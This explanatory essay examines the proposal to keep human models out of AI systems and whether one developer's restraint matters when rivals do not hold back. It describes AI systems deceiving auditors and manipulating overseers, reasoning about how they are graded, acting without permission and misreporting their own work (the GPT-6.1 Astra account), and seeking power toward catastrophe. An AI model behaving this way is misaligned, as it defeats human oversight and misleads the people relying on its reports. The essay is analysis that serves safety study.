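# Keeping human models out of AI when rival developers do not

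## What it means to keep human models out of AI

Keeping human models out of AI is a proposed strategy for making advanced AI safer. Developers who follow it build systems that do useful work, usually in science or engineering, but contain as little information as possible about what people want, how they think and what they are likely to do. Proponents hope such systems would be bad at manipulating people, and that people could put more trust in their own checks of the systems' work.

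A *human model* is anything in an AI system that represents human preferences, approval, thinking or behaviour well enough to predict them. AI researchers also call a whole trained system a "model", as in "language model", but a human model is something inside such a system. It need not be a separate component. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes. Whatever a chatbot uses to predict which tone will calm an angry customer would count too.

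AI systems often contain human models that nobody put there on purpose. An *implicit human model* is one that a system picked up from data, task design or feedback that carries traces of people. Developers design and train a *human-model-free system* to contain as little human modeling as possible. This is an ideal that real systems approximate to varying degrees. A *human-modeling system* contains rich human models, as today's general language models do.

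### The transit system that looks good

The central worry is that people can approve of things that are not good for them. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish our actual preferences, meaning what we would want on reflection, from the procedures we use to evaluate them, such as approval after a quick look with limited information. Human models capture the procedures, so a system that optimises hard for approval can produce outcomes that people approve of but would not want on reflection. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimises for it.

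They give the example of a team that has built an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities across most intellectual work) and wants it to design the mass transit network of a new city. The team is not certain that the system is safe, so it first runs the system in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data about an invented city. It then tries stranger invented cities to see whether the designs stay good. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the team go ahead with the real city?

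That depends on whether the system models humans. Write $G$ for "the design is good" and $L$ for "the design looks good to the team". The team observes $L$ and wants to know $G$, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Kumar and Garrabrant make their argument without numbers, but some invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose half of the designs the system might produce are good, and the team approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design the team approves is then good with probability 0.9. Now suppose the system also has an accurate model of what impresses the team, and this lets it get 80% of the bad designs approved. The probability that an approved design is good falls to about 0.53, even though the team is just as careful as before.

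The authors describe this as a loss of independent audits. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the team's judgement (roughly, how much you can learn about one from the other), and an audit is less useful when the system already reflects the auditor's judgement. They compare this to an exam, where the more a student studies past papers instead of the subject, the more the score reflects skill at passing rather than knowledge of the subject.

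Leaving out human models does not entirely remove the problem. If the team repeatedly rejects odd designs, debugs the system and tries again, it selects for systems that get past the team. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not within the system's search for each answer.

The transit example is a thought experiment, and a fairly easy case. Anyone can measure travel times and reliability without asking for opinions, so whether a design is good is clearly distinct from whether it looks good. An independent standard is much harder to define for a task like advising a government. Still, systems that reason about their graders already exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning, in the working it writes out before an answer, about how it will be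 graded or rewarded. The grader may be another program, so what the model knows about it is not always a human model in the strict sense, but it is the same kind of knowledge and weakens an audit in the same way.

### The other reasons for caution

A second group of arguments concerns bugs. Even with a sound theory of safe AGI, the first developers might implement it wrongly, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended design to be safe as well. They expect errors to do more damage when the system's behaviour depends on knowledge of human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign that makes the system pursue the opposite of its objective, which would be horrible if the objective is about what people value but only strange if it is about puzzles. A similar bug occurred on a small scale at OpenAI during work on the language model GPT-2. It flipped the sign of the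 reward but left the text fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The staff were asleep and found out when training had finished.

Manipulation belongs to the same group. A good psychological model of its overseers makes it much easier for an AI system to hide activity from them or find the loophole they will overlook. In the paper's words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." An outsider can also gain leverage over an AI system by threatening its owners' values, if the system models those values accurately and acts to satisfy them.

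The last two reasons are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and running it carelessly would then be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system that learns to predict people might develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think such unexpected agents add little risk, and they note that both worries depend on the claim that modeling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like. The case for the strategy depends on the arguments about audits and manipulation and can stand without these two.

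By the time of a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant's main emphasis had shifted to oversight. Garrabrant thought people inspecting a system might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about humans. Distinguishing honest from manipulative reasoning about humans seemed far harder, so it was safer to avoid human modeling altogether. This argument depends on people being able to detect human models.

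### What the proposal's authors concede

Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive, and they list four difficulties.

The most basic difficulty with leaving out human models is making the system useful. Even if a system without them could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how its owners would use it to bring about a better future, since it would have no information about what "better" means. People would have to translate their aims into well-specified tasks that don't refer to people, or have another system without human models do it for them.

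Human models can also be implicit. The description of a transit network contains information about its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. Excluding all such information would rule out almost everything outside fundamental physics, because people chose most of the categories used to state problems. That standard seems wrong, because the restriction is meant to avoid particular hazards, above all deceived auditors, and a faint trace of a puzzle's designer does not obviously help a system deceive anyone. "No human models" can therefore only be shorthand for very few human models, and none of the dangerous kind.

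The third difficulty is specification. Objectives that people write out explicitly tend to omit things they care about, which is why much safety research has the machine work out what people meant. Nobody currently knows how to automate that without human models. Finally, modeling humans may be the best way to perform well on some tasks. A developer automating a human skill may end up copying how people do it, and the system may also pick up information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

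"Thoughts on Human Models" concludes that a developer should decide early whether to model humans at all, because human modeling should be done very well if it is a good idea and avoided entirely if it is a bad one. The paper's term for this choice is a "configuration bit".

### A matter of degree

The concession about implicit models makes it hard to treat human modeling as a bit, either present or absent. In the 2021 conversation, Shah suggested a scale from 0 to 10 for how much human modeling a system does. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself would sit near the bottom, and a system that writes sales pitches would sit near the top.

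Shah's main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends largely on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. A system can learn physics from human teachers and end up knowing little about humans, while a system for marketing has to know about them however it learns.

Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. Developers can reward a system for results alone, and a result such as a correct proof may have very little to do with people. Many safety methods also have people judge the process by which the system reached its answer, and those judgements contain a lot of information about how the judges think. Shah largely accepted this for scientific work. Using numbers described as made up, Shah suggested that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps 1% in a marketing system that already had a great deal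 of it. Developers who want a scientific system with few human models therefore face a trade-off, because some of the most promising ways of supervising its reasoning would put human models back in.

Training data is another source of human models, and probably the biggest one for current language models. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a virtual world that a program generates from rules to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Using a general language model for physics does not lower its place on Shah's scale, because the model still has everything it learned about people. The task determines how much a system models humans only when developers train it for that task from the start.

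### STEM AI

The most concrete design for such a system comes from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called it STEM AI. Developers train a system purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which show what goes on inside a trained system, to make sure that it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. The system might fold proteins or develop nanotechnology, but it would lack complex models of human behaviour that it could use to trick its operators.

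Hubinger argues that in the limit of ever better performance, the best STEM AI would probably acquire instrumental goals, such as getting resources, that put it at odds with people. The design therefore relies on keeping systems from reaching that limit in practice. Confining a system to STEM topics isn't quite enough to do this, since a system that considers only its sandbox could still create other systems that look beyond it. Hubinger suggests that developers could close this gap by trying to stop the system from running any internal search for ways to achieve objectives, or by making sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it ignores longer-run consequences. Either condition might be easier to enforce if the system has no humans to model, because modeling an agent tends to make a system more like an agent.

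Shah raised a related doubt in 2021. Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of humans would keep a system somewhat smarter than people from betraying them successfully. But a vastly smarter system with its own goals would have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and might learn quickly. On this view, STEM AI is a temporary plan, and Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on it forever.

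STEM AI is also the only one of Hubinger's eleven designs that cannot help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That work requires reasoning about humans, which STEM AI avoids in order to be safe. Hubinger therefore warns that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be aligned.

### Current practice

Leading developers do nearly the opposite of this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including general web content and other human-generated text. The company also used people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, where their settings allowed it, and paid experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work. The summary also covers later releases in the same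 model's lifecycle.

The other large companies describe similar training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same range of more than 10 trillion tokens and lists preference data for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a system learns from rewards. In the system card for the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models by selecting the responses they prefer. Google trained its Gemini 3 Pro family first on web documents, code, images, audio and video, and then on data that included human preferences, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Preference data is a record of human approval for a machine to learn from, which is very nearly what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind in 2019.

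Ineffable Intelligence is a partial exception. Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Silver, a Google DeepMind researcher and a prominent advocate of learning from experience over learning from historical data, was leaving to found the company. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia, an investor in the company, describes a planned system that would learn only from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation. The stated aim is to surpass human knowledge, not to avoid human models. A system that learned this way could still come to model people if its environment contained any.

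A developer that adopted the restriction would give up the data and feedback its competitors build on. Both founding texts cover this possible handicap. Kumar and Garrabrant list performance among the difficulties, and Hubinger asks of every design, including STEM AI, whether a team with a lead could use it without losing that lead, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. Neither text resolves whether one developer should keep to the restriction while others go on building human-modeling systems. Kumar and Garrabrant write about how to design a first AGI, and beyond the single project they ask only that the field promote some lines of research over others. Hubinger expressly leaves out plans that rely on global coordination not to build advanced AI. Both texts describe something one builder might do while every other builder remains free to train on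 whatever people have written and said.

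## One-sided, conditional and joint restraint

A developer that wants to keep human models out of its systems has to decide how to respond to rivals that won't. It can keep the restriction whatever they do, commit to it only if they do too, or try to bind all developers to it jointly. An objection to one of these options often doesn't apply to another.

*One-sided restraint* is restraint that a developer keeps up whatever its rivals do. It starts for the developer's own reasons, such as a bad test result or a principle adopted at the start, and ends when the developer changes its mind. The board can insist on it and staff can threaten to leave if the developer abandons it, but rivals and governments usually cannot enforce it.

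*Conditional restraint* is restraint that a developer promises only if, or only as long as, named rivals do the same. The developer usually also judges whether the condition is met, so it can interpret unclear evidence in its own favour. The rivals can enforce the promise only by dropping their own restraint in response.

*Joint restraint* is restraint that several parties owe one another under an agreement or a law that binds them all. It starts on the date the parties or legislators set and ends on the terms they wrote, through expiry, withdrawal or repeal. If one party breaches it, another party, a regulator or a court can act.

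Matching conditional promises can look like an agreement but fail to produce any restraint. If two companies each announce that they will give up human models once the other has, both may be sincere and still never act, because each is waiting for the other. An agreement solves this with a common start date. If one company then cheats, an agreement can also give the other remedies short of returning to human models itself, whereas a conditional promise only releases it from its commitment.

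### What the restraint is for

A developer that keeps human models out of its AI may be trying to make its own system safe, to lower the risk to the world, or to influence other developers by example. It may have all three aims, but achieving one doesn't guarantee achieving the others.

Some invented numbers show how the first two come apart. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

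$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2) = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$$

If one developer now cuts its own chance to 1%, it has nearly achieved its aim of a safe system, but the total falls only to about 11%, and nearly all of that comes from its rival. If holding back also let the rival pull ahead and take more risks, raising the rival's chance to 20%, the total would be about 21%, slightly worse than before anyone held back.

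Restraint that works by example is harder to quantify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible, then letting competition for recruits, customers and good press push other companies to match them. It does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. He adds that the leading company has more influence than the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If a developer loses the lead because it keeps human models out of its AI, its example will also have less influence, and may show other developers that the restriction is a competitive disadvantage.

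### Anthropic's promise and what replaced it

These distinctions can be tested against company policies, though those policies concern safeguards and pauses rather than human models. They are evidence of how companies word their promises when rivals have made none, and of what companies do when keeping a promise becomes burdensome.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the protections each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This restraint was one-sided, since Anthropic later described the promise as applying "without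 regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that promise, citing a collective action problem. Society cares about the total risk from all developers, and if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company's aim changed from making its own models acceptably safe to lowering the total risk, and it concluded that its old promise might not serve the new aim.

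The new policy has three parts. The first is a set of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do. The second is a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The third is a short appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations grows as models become more capable. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. At that level, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep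 comprehensive logs of AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish reports. The policy therefore still includes one-sided restraint, but mainly where the company already knows how to achieve it.

In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gives a fuller account than the policy does. It lists three difficulties, and only part of this has to do with rivals:

- The thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish.
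- Politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government had done little on AI safety.
- The strongest protections might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which says that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

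These reasons apply unevenly to human models. The impossibility argument mostly doesn't apply, because a developer can leave human text out of its training data without anyone's help, although the result may not be a product anyone wants. The blurriness is worse. Many tests exist for biological knowledge, but human modeling comes in degrees and arises without being intended, so a company could argue for years about whether its physics system has too much of it. The collective action problem applies in full.

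### The competitor-contingent commitments

The newest version of the appendix is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. Two of the appendix's three rows apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to increase further.

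The first row applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The promise therefore applies when caution puts Anthropic at the least disadvantage. It isn't quite conditional restraint in the sense defined above, because it depends on rivals being far behind rather than on their behaving well.

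Another row covers the case where competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay until it can. This is conditional restraint in the strict sense, and the commitment no longer applies if even one of those competitors can't make that argument.

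The remaining row, "general upleveling", covers individual protections for models at any level. If a competitor adopts a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

No row in the appendix covers close rivals with weak protections. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the rewrite, and any developer considering the human-model restriction today faces it too. Anthropic does say there that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, a point that version 3.1 added in April after readers asked for clearer language. This leaves Anthropic free to pause but does not commit it to doing so.

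The commitments are also hard for an outsider to enforce. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a row applies and will have to use its judgement. It has revised its definition of "highly capable" in two of the four updates since February, and says the underlying threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The board can change the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the policy has had nine versions in under three years.

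Anthropic makes it somewhat harder to use competitors as an excuse. If it judges that the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to the risk other developers already impose, its published risk report must compare its protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to press for regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A company that kept human models in its systems "because everyone else does" could accept the same duty, and readers could at least see how much its decision depended on that excuse.

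### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's policy works the opposite way. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a system with dangerous capabilities, and for the most dangerous systems, during development as well. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

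Both companies let rivals' conduct affect their own. OpenAI is restrained until a rival misbehaves, while Anthropic's competitors row commits it to nothing until all the relevant rivals behave well. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is common, because OpenAI's safeguards then stay in place and Anthropic's commitment never starts. But one rival's bad release can loosen OpenAI's requirements, and the condition about overall risk is less strict than it sounds, because once a dangerous system is on the market, a company can argue that a second one adds little risk.

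The adjustment clause may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company was still applying it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as its first model to reach the framework's top level for cybersecurity. The same 2025 update says that OpenAI will handle persuasion risks outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political use. The clause therefore doesn't govern the capability that a ban on human models would limit most.

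### Broken promises and unpromised restraint

Anthropic's change of policy drew heavy criticism. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. It came just days before the company's stock market debut, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, November 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

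The critics have a point about what Anthropic gave up, because anyone could have caught it breaking the 2023 promise by looking at Anthropic alone. To catch it breaking the new commitments, an outsider would need to know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are and how well those competitors protect them. But a promise also gives little assurance if the company expects to be unable to keep it. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. If its assessment of the higher levels is right, it had to choose between openly weakening the promise and keeping one that meant little. It could still have kept a narrower unconditional promise, such as pausing for a fixed period at each threshold, and none of its stated reasons shows that this would have been impossible.

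Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are large. This argument is against a general halt, and it applies less to one company's promise to hold back one model.

Companies sometimes hold back alone without having promised to. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for this reason. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it would go ahead without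 permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models that autumn.

This was one-sided restraint. OpenAI's own tests prompted it, no competitor had to reciprocate, and OpenAI decided when to end it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). The case shows that one-sided restraint is sometimes possible despite competition. It is weaker evidence that a company could give up human models, because OpenAI skipped only one release and kept working on more capable systems. Skipping it also partly served OpenAI's commercial interests, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. A developer that gave up human models would permanently lose much of an ability customers do want, which is understanding what they mean.

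Two months later, when it had already dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. So a company can keep practising one-sided restraint after dropping it from its policy, but rivals, employees and regulators cannot plan on a pause that the company isn't required to take.

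In the same announcement, Amodei proposed that a law require every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The proposed joint wait is roughly four to six times as long as the one-sided one. Anthropic may have reasons other than competition for starting small, since it calls the shorter wait an experiment.

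OpenAI called for joint restraint on the same day, 30 November. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI argued a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and said that pausing training and evaluation of its own most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The summary also notes that OpenAI did not specify the threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Without those details and someone who can order a pause, the proposal only invites joint restraint.

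### The human-model restriction in three forms

A conditional version, modelled on Anthropic's competitors row, might read:

> We will keep human models out of our advanced AI systems once we have strong evidence that Companies A, B and C keep them out of theirs, and for as long as that evidence holds.

Today this would not bind the developer making it. The leading companies train on human writing and human preferences, so the condition will stay unmet until one of them stops first. Copying OpenAI's clause wouldn't help, because a promise to leave out human models until a rival released a human-modeling system would lapse the day it was made. A promise that holds only while the developer has a long lead could at least take effect, but according to Amodei such leads hardly exist among the US companies.

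A joint version needs more text, because the parties have to settle in advance what a conditional promise leaves to its author:

> From an agreed date, each party will keep human models out of the classes of AI system listed in the annex. Each party will open its training records and finished systems to a common inspectorate, which may order a party to stop training. A party may withdraw after twelve months' notice.

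Under a joint agreement, the parties can begin restraint without having to guess one another's intentions, and a party that suspects cheating can ask for an inspection before it abandons its own restraint. But the agreement binds only those who sign it. If three American companies joined and a Chinese one did not, the three would owe one another restraint, while their restraint towards the fourth would still be one-sided.

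The one-sided version is the shortest:

> We will keep human models out of our advanced AI systems, whatever other developers do. Only a public vote of our board can change this policy, and no change takes effect for a year.

The second sentence is there because nobody outside the company can enforce the first. A year's delay would not stop a determined board, but it would stop a company from quietly dropping the rule as soon as a rival's product overtook its own. This is the only version that a developer could adopt tomorrow without anyone's consent, and it could make that developer's own systems easier to check. It does not bind anyone else, so it lowers the risk to the world only by the amount that the developer's own systems would have added, or to the extent that others choose to follow.

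## The argument that one-sided restraint is pointless

If one developer gives up human models and its rivals do not, everyone still has to live with the rivals' systems. A critic can turn this into an argument with three premises:

1. Any developer's human-modeling system could cause a catastrophe.
2. Rivals will build such systems.
3. The restrained developer can neither stop its rivals nor protect other people from what they build.

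The critic concludes that the developer's restraint does not change the outcome. This argument is a reconstruction, and the writers who support its premises were mostly arguing about something else.

Whether one-sided restraint reduces risk is a separate question from how much the developer loses by it. In a harsher version of the argument, restraint increases the danger, because customers and money move to less careful rivals or because the restrained developer's inventions make the rivals' work easier. Anthropic gave a version of this worry as its reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

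### One dangerous system is enough

The best case that any developer's system could be enough to kill everyone comes from *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) by Rob Bensinger, then on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger considers AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. He argues that such a system will by default steer towards particular outcomes, because difficult scientific work requires it. More power and resources will usually help it reach those outcomes, whatever they are, and people are both a possible threat and a drain on resources. So a system that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake will kill everyone if it finds a reliable way to do so that uses few resources, even if its developer intended no harm. Other AI systems that don't value human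 survival would have no reason to intervene.

This argument is hard to use here because the danger it describes comes from the ability to do science, which is the purpose of Hubinger's STEM AI, and not from human models. A system that knows almost nothing about people may not understand its situation, which would remove one of the argument's conditions, but Bensinger gives two reasons to doubt this. First, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, asks why a system that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans. Second, topics are entangled in any realistic domain, so training a system to stop whenever its thoughts approach a dangerous topic is likely either to fail or to cripple it.

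A critic who accepts all of this should doubt that the restrained developer's own system is safe, whatever rivals do. The objection that rivals make restraint pointless is narrower than it first appears, because a critic who raises it has to believe that leaving out human models works for the developer that does it.

### Three developers

The premise also says only that a rival's system *could* cause a catastrophe. The conclusion that restraint changes nothing needs a rival's system that *will* cause one. Adding a third developer to the earlier invented example shows how much depends on this. Each of the three has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one is

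$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

Now one developer gives up human models, and its own risk falls to 2%:

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.9^2 = 0.206$$

The total falls from 27.1% to 20.6%. Most of the danger remains, but 6.5 percentage points is a very large reduction when the danger is a global catastrophe. More generally, if a developer cuts its risk from $p$ to $p'$ while its rivals' risks $q_1, \dots, q_n$ stay the same, the total falls by

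$$(p - p')(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)$$

The part after $(p-p')$ is the chance that no rival causes a catastrophe. Restraint is strictly pointless only if that chance is zero. Even if each of the two rivals had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the restrained developer would lower the total risk by two percentage points.

The backfire version does better. Suppose the restrained developer's customers move to its two rivals, who spend the extra revenue on larger systems and take less care, so that each rival's risk rises to 14%:

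$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.86^2 = 0.275$$

That is slightly worse than if nobody had held back. Restraint breaks even if each rival's risk rises to about 13.75%. The restrained developer cut its risk by 8 percentage points, and its rivals' risks would have to rise by about 7.5 points in total to cancel the benefit. So a critic who predicts that restraint will backfire must assume that almost all of the risk will move to the rivals.

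Whether the danger would move with the customers depends on where it comes from. If a catastrophe is most likely to start with the most capable system anyone trains, a few million extra users add little directly to the risk from a rival, though their subscriptions might pay for its next training run. If the danger grows with the number of businesses that let AI systems act for them, it moves with the customers much more directly. The 14% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate.

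### When the same flaw affects everyone

All of this assumes that the developers' risks are independent, which they probably aren't. The leading companies train on similar web text and similar records of human approval, so a flaw in one company's system may well be present in the others. But some failures are limited to one company, such as the flipped sign in OpenAI's work on GPT-2, which was a bug in its own code.

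To see how much this matters, suppose that some or all of each human-modeling developer's risk comes from a common flaw that would affect all such systems at once. The restrained developer escapes that flaw but keeps a separate 2% risk of its own. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

| Share of risk from a common flaw | Nobody holds back | One developer holds back | One holds back and rivals rise to 14% |
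|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| Half | 19.2% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| All | 10.0% | 11.8% | 15.7% |

Correlated risk weakens the case for restraint. When half the risk is common, holding back lowers the total by less than three points, and a backfire raises it by about as much as restraint would otherwise have lowered it. When all the risk is common, holding back raises the total even if rivals don't change, because the two rivals would fail together or not at all, and the third developer's different kind of system adds another way to fail.

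That last result depends on the remaining 2% being separate from the rivals' risk. If the restrained developer's system failed only in cases where the rivals' systems failed anyway, the total would stay at 10%, and the restraint would be pointless, as the critic says. But we have some reason to expect separate failures. In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. A system that doesn't learn how to reason from people has to learn some other way, perhaps through something like an evolutionary search, and its reasoning could be alien and hard to follow.

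### How many rivals there are

Rival developers have already built AI systems that model humans. The more important question is how many developers will go on to build systems capable of causing a catastrophe. Bensinger expects that if some early developers can build such AI, many others will soon be able to, and some of them will do it. The evidence is that other groups took far less than ten years to match GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that plenty of people think worries about alignment are silly. Even if the first developers are careful enough, someone less careful may follow within months or a few years.

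The argument that one-sided restraint is pointless gets much stronger as the number of rivals grows. If a developer has two rivals that each carry a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, cutting its own risk from 10% to 2% lowers the total risk by 6.5 percentage points. With twenty such rivals, the same cut lowers the total by about one point, and with fifty, by 0.04 points, because a catastrophe is then almost certain anyway. These figures again assume that the risks are independent, but a developer that expects fifty reckless competitors has little reason to think its own restraint will decide the outcome.

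The rivals don't all appear at once, though, so restraint can still give people more time. Suppose each of the three developers has a 10% risk *per year*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years is about 21% if nobody holds back and 32% if one developer does. Anyone who accepts the argument from proliferation should care about this difference, because Bensinger traces much of the difficulty to time pressure. With decades instead of months, people could try things, fail, learn and build political support for regulation.

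Bensinger also says the spread could be stopped by a heavily enforced global ban or by a *pivotal act*, a single use of advanced AI that ends the danger from all other developers' AI. The proliferation argument therefore implies that somebody has to stop the developers who don't hold back, which is a good reason not to rely on one-sided restraint alone. But it doesn't follow that a developer should build a human-modeling system itself.

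The prediction that rivals will go ahead is also partly self-fulfilling. If each of three companies builds human-modeling systems because it expects the other two to, all three predictions come true, and each company can point to the others as evidence that it was right.

### Whether a restrained developer could stop the others

Most of the published disagreement is about whether a restrained developer could do anything about its rivals. In a 2019 comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, Shah accepted their reasoning about the dangers of human models but not their strategy. Shah argued that systems without human models would be much less useful, so the strategy works only if nobody builds the most useful systems before someone has solved the problems with human models. Shah saw this happening only if global coordination is very strong, or if one developer (or a group with the same aims)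 suddenly leaps ahead of everyone else and performs a pivotal act.

Shah largely set coordination aside, guessing that Kumar and Garrabrant did not have it in mind, and asked when the absence of human models would matter for a developer with a decisive lead. If it matters only after the pivotal act, there is little need for research now, since the winner could forbid human models and then take its time. If it matters before, the leading developer needs a system that helps it take control of the world's AI development but cannot consider how people will respond to any step. The developer's staff would have to come up with the plan, and the system could contribute only narrow "superpowers" such as a powerful new technology. The safety measures would also have to be loose enough to allow all this. Shah thought this would be particularly hard, but admitted to having no strong argument beyond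 intuition.

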